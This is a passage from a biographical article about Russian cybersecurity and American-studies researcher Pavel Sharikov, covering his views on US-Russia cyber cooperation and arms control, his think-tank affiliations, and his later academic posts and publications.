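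Sharikov is more hopeful than the Americans about cooperation on cybercrime. When criminals with some presence in Russia attacked the American company Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, Joe Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, and Sharikov thought this was the kind of case the two countries could have worked on together. The Americans cited Moscow's attempts to prevent the extradition of accused hackers in at least four recent cases, and the US indictment of two Russian security service officers for working with criminals. Their scepticism seems better founded because it is based on Moscow's actions, while Sharikov's argument relies on its declarations.

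He was also encouraged that 193 states, including Russia and the United States, had reaffirmed 11 voluntary norms at the United Nations in March 2021, though he called the consensus fragile. In a table first published in 2020 by Riddle, an online journal about Russia, he had compared the countries that co-sponsored rival Russian and American resolutions. Russia's supporters were much less technologically advanced and scored worse on political freedom.

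By this time his view of arms control had changed. In 2019 he had cited the ABM Treaty as a model, but two years later he wrote that a binding cyber treaty was "out of the question at least for now" and that constant dialogue would achieve more than bans. He still drew on the Cold War experience of negotiating with an enemy. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests took eight years to negotiate, and Soviet officers at one set of talks reportedly would not discuss some weapons in front of their own diplomats. He still rejected deterrence as a model, now partly because of the number of cyberattacks. Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent even one attack, while the Pentagon reportedly blocks about 36 million attempted email breaches a day.

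### Expert networks

Sharikov has said he belongs to three expert networks. The best documented is the Russian International Affairs Council. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov chaired its board of trustees in 2017, and in May of that year the council published a policy brief, *Suggestions on Russia-U.S. Cooperation in Cybersecurity* (McConnell, Sharikov and Smekalova, 2017). One of his co-authors coordinated the council's dialogue with Americans on cybersecurity, and the other was a vice president of the EastWest Institute.

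Sharikov is also an expert of the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian forum best known for its annual meeting with Vladimir Putin, and a member of the Younger Generation Leadership Network, which brings together younger professionals from Russia, Europe and North America to discuss security. He mentioned both affiliations in the CISSM interview, and his EastWest profile lists them too, but there is no record of particular work he did with either group.

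His connection with the EastWest Institute is less clear. EastWest's profile page, *Pavel Sharikov*, lists him as "Senior Fellow" but describes only his work at ISKRAN and Moscow State University. The title may refer to an outside fellowship, since EastWest published his 2019 essay. It is a little more likely to be a shortened form of his ISKRAN rank, senior research fellow, because the 2017 brief lists him by his ISKRAN post even though an EastWest executive co-wrote it. Either way, he was probably not on EastWest's staff. EastWest passed its cyber programmes to another organisation in early 2021.

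Any link between Sharikov and the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank on nuclear non-proliferation, is unconfirmed. He did not mention the center to CISSM, and it is not in his EastWest profile. He cites one of its publications in a footnote to the 2020 paper, but that is not evidence of membership.

### The Institute of Europe and MGIMO

According to the author's note in the 2020 working paper, Sharikov was a reporter for Russian news agencies before he became an academic, and he ran ISKRAN's Center for Applied Research from 2011 to 2019. He therefore gave up that post around the time he left for Maryland, not when he left the institute. The note gives the same doubtful 2002 date for his research fellowship as the EastWest profile, in nearly the same words, so he probably supplied both texts.

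He left ISKRAN in 2021 and is now a leading researcher in the department of European integration studies at the Institute of Europe, also part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. His profile there does not give a reason for the move. It lists American domestic politics first among his interests and also includes transatlantic relations.

By early 2023 Sharikov was also a senior research fellow at the Institute of International Studies of MGIMO University, which trains Russian diplomats. The author's note to his public diplomacy article in Moscow State University's journal lists the post, but his Institute of Europe profile does not, so it is unclear when he started or whether he still holds it.

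The article is about public diplomacy, a government's effort to win over foreign publics. Sharikov had discussed such activities in 2020 as a source of Russian complaints, and here he looks at them from the American side, as a product of the country's own political development. He argues that American politics has gradually come to include more of the population over almost 250 years, and that publicity campaigns have become central to political competition at home. The internet then gave the government new ways to campaign abroad, while the growth of social networks created new problems of information security. He suggests that researchers study relations between the United States and the European Union next, because shared values there make it easier to see what public diplomacy can and cannot do.

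His most recent listed publication is a 2024 chapter, "Finances in U.S. Presidential Races", in an American book series on sociology. It is closer to American studies than to cybersecurity, though the 2020 paper also touched on the rules that keep foreign money out of American campaigns. The Wilson Center's older profile, *Pavel Sharikov*, credits him with more than 100 articles and regular comment in the Russian media, while the Institute of Europe counts more than 80 publications.

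No publication or comment by Sharikov from 2025 or 2026 is easy to find. The Institute of Europe's undated profile of him is the best evidence of his current post.
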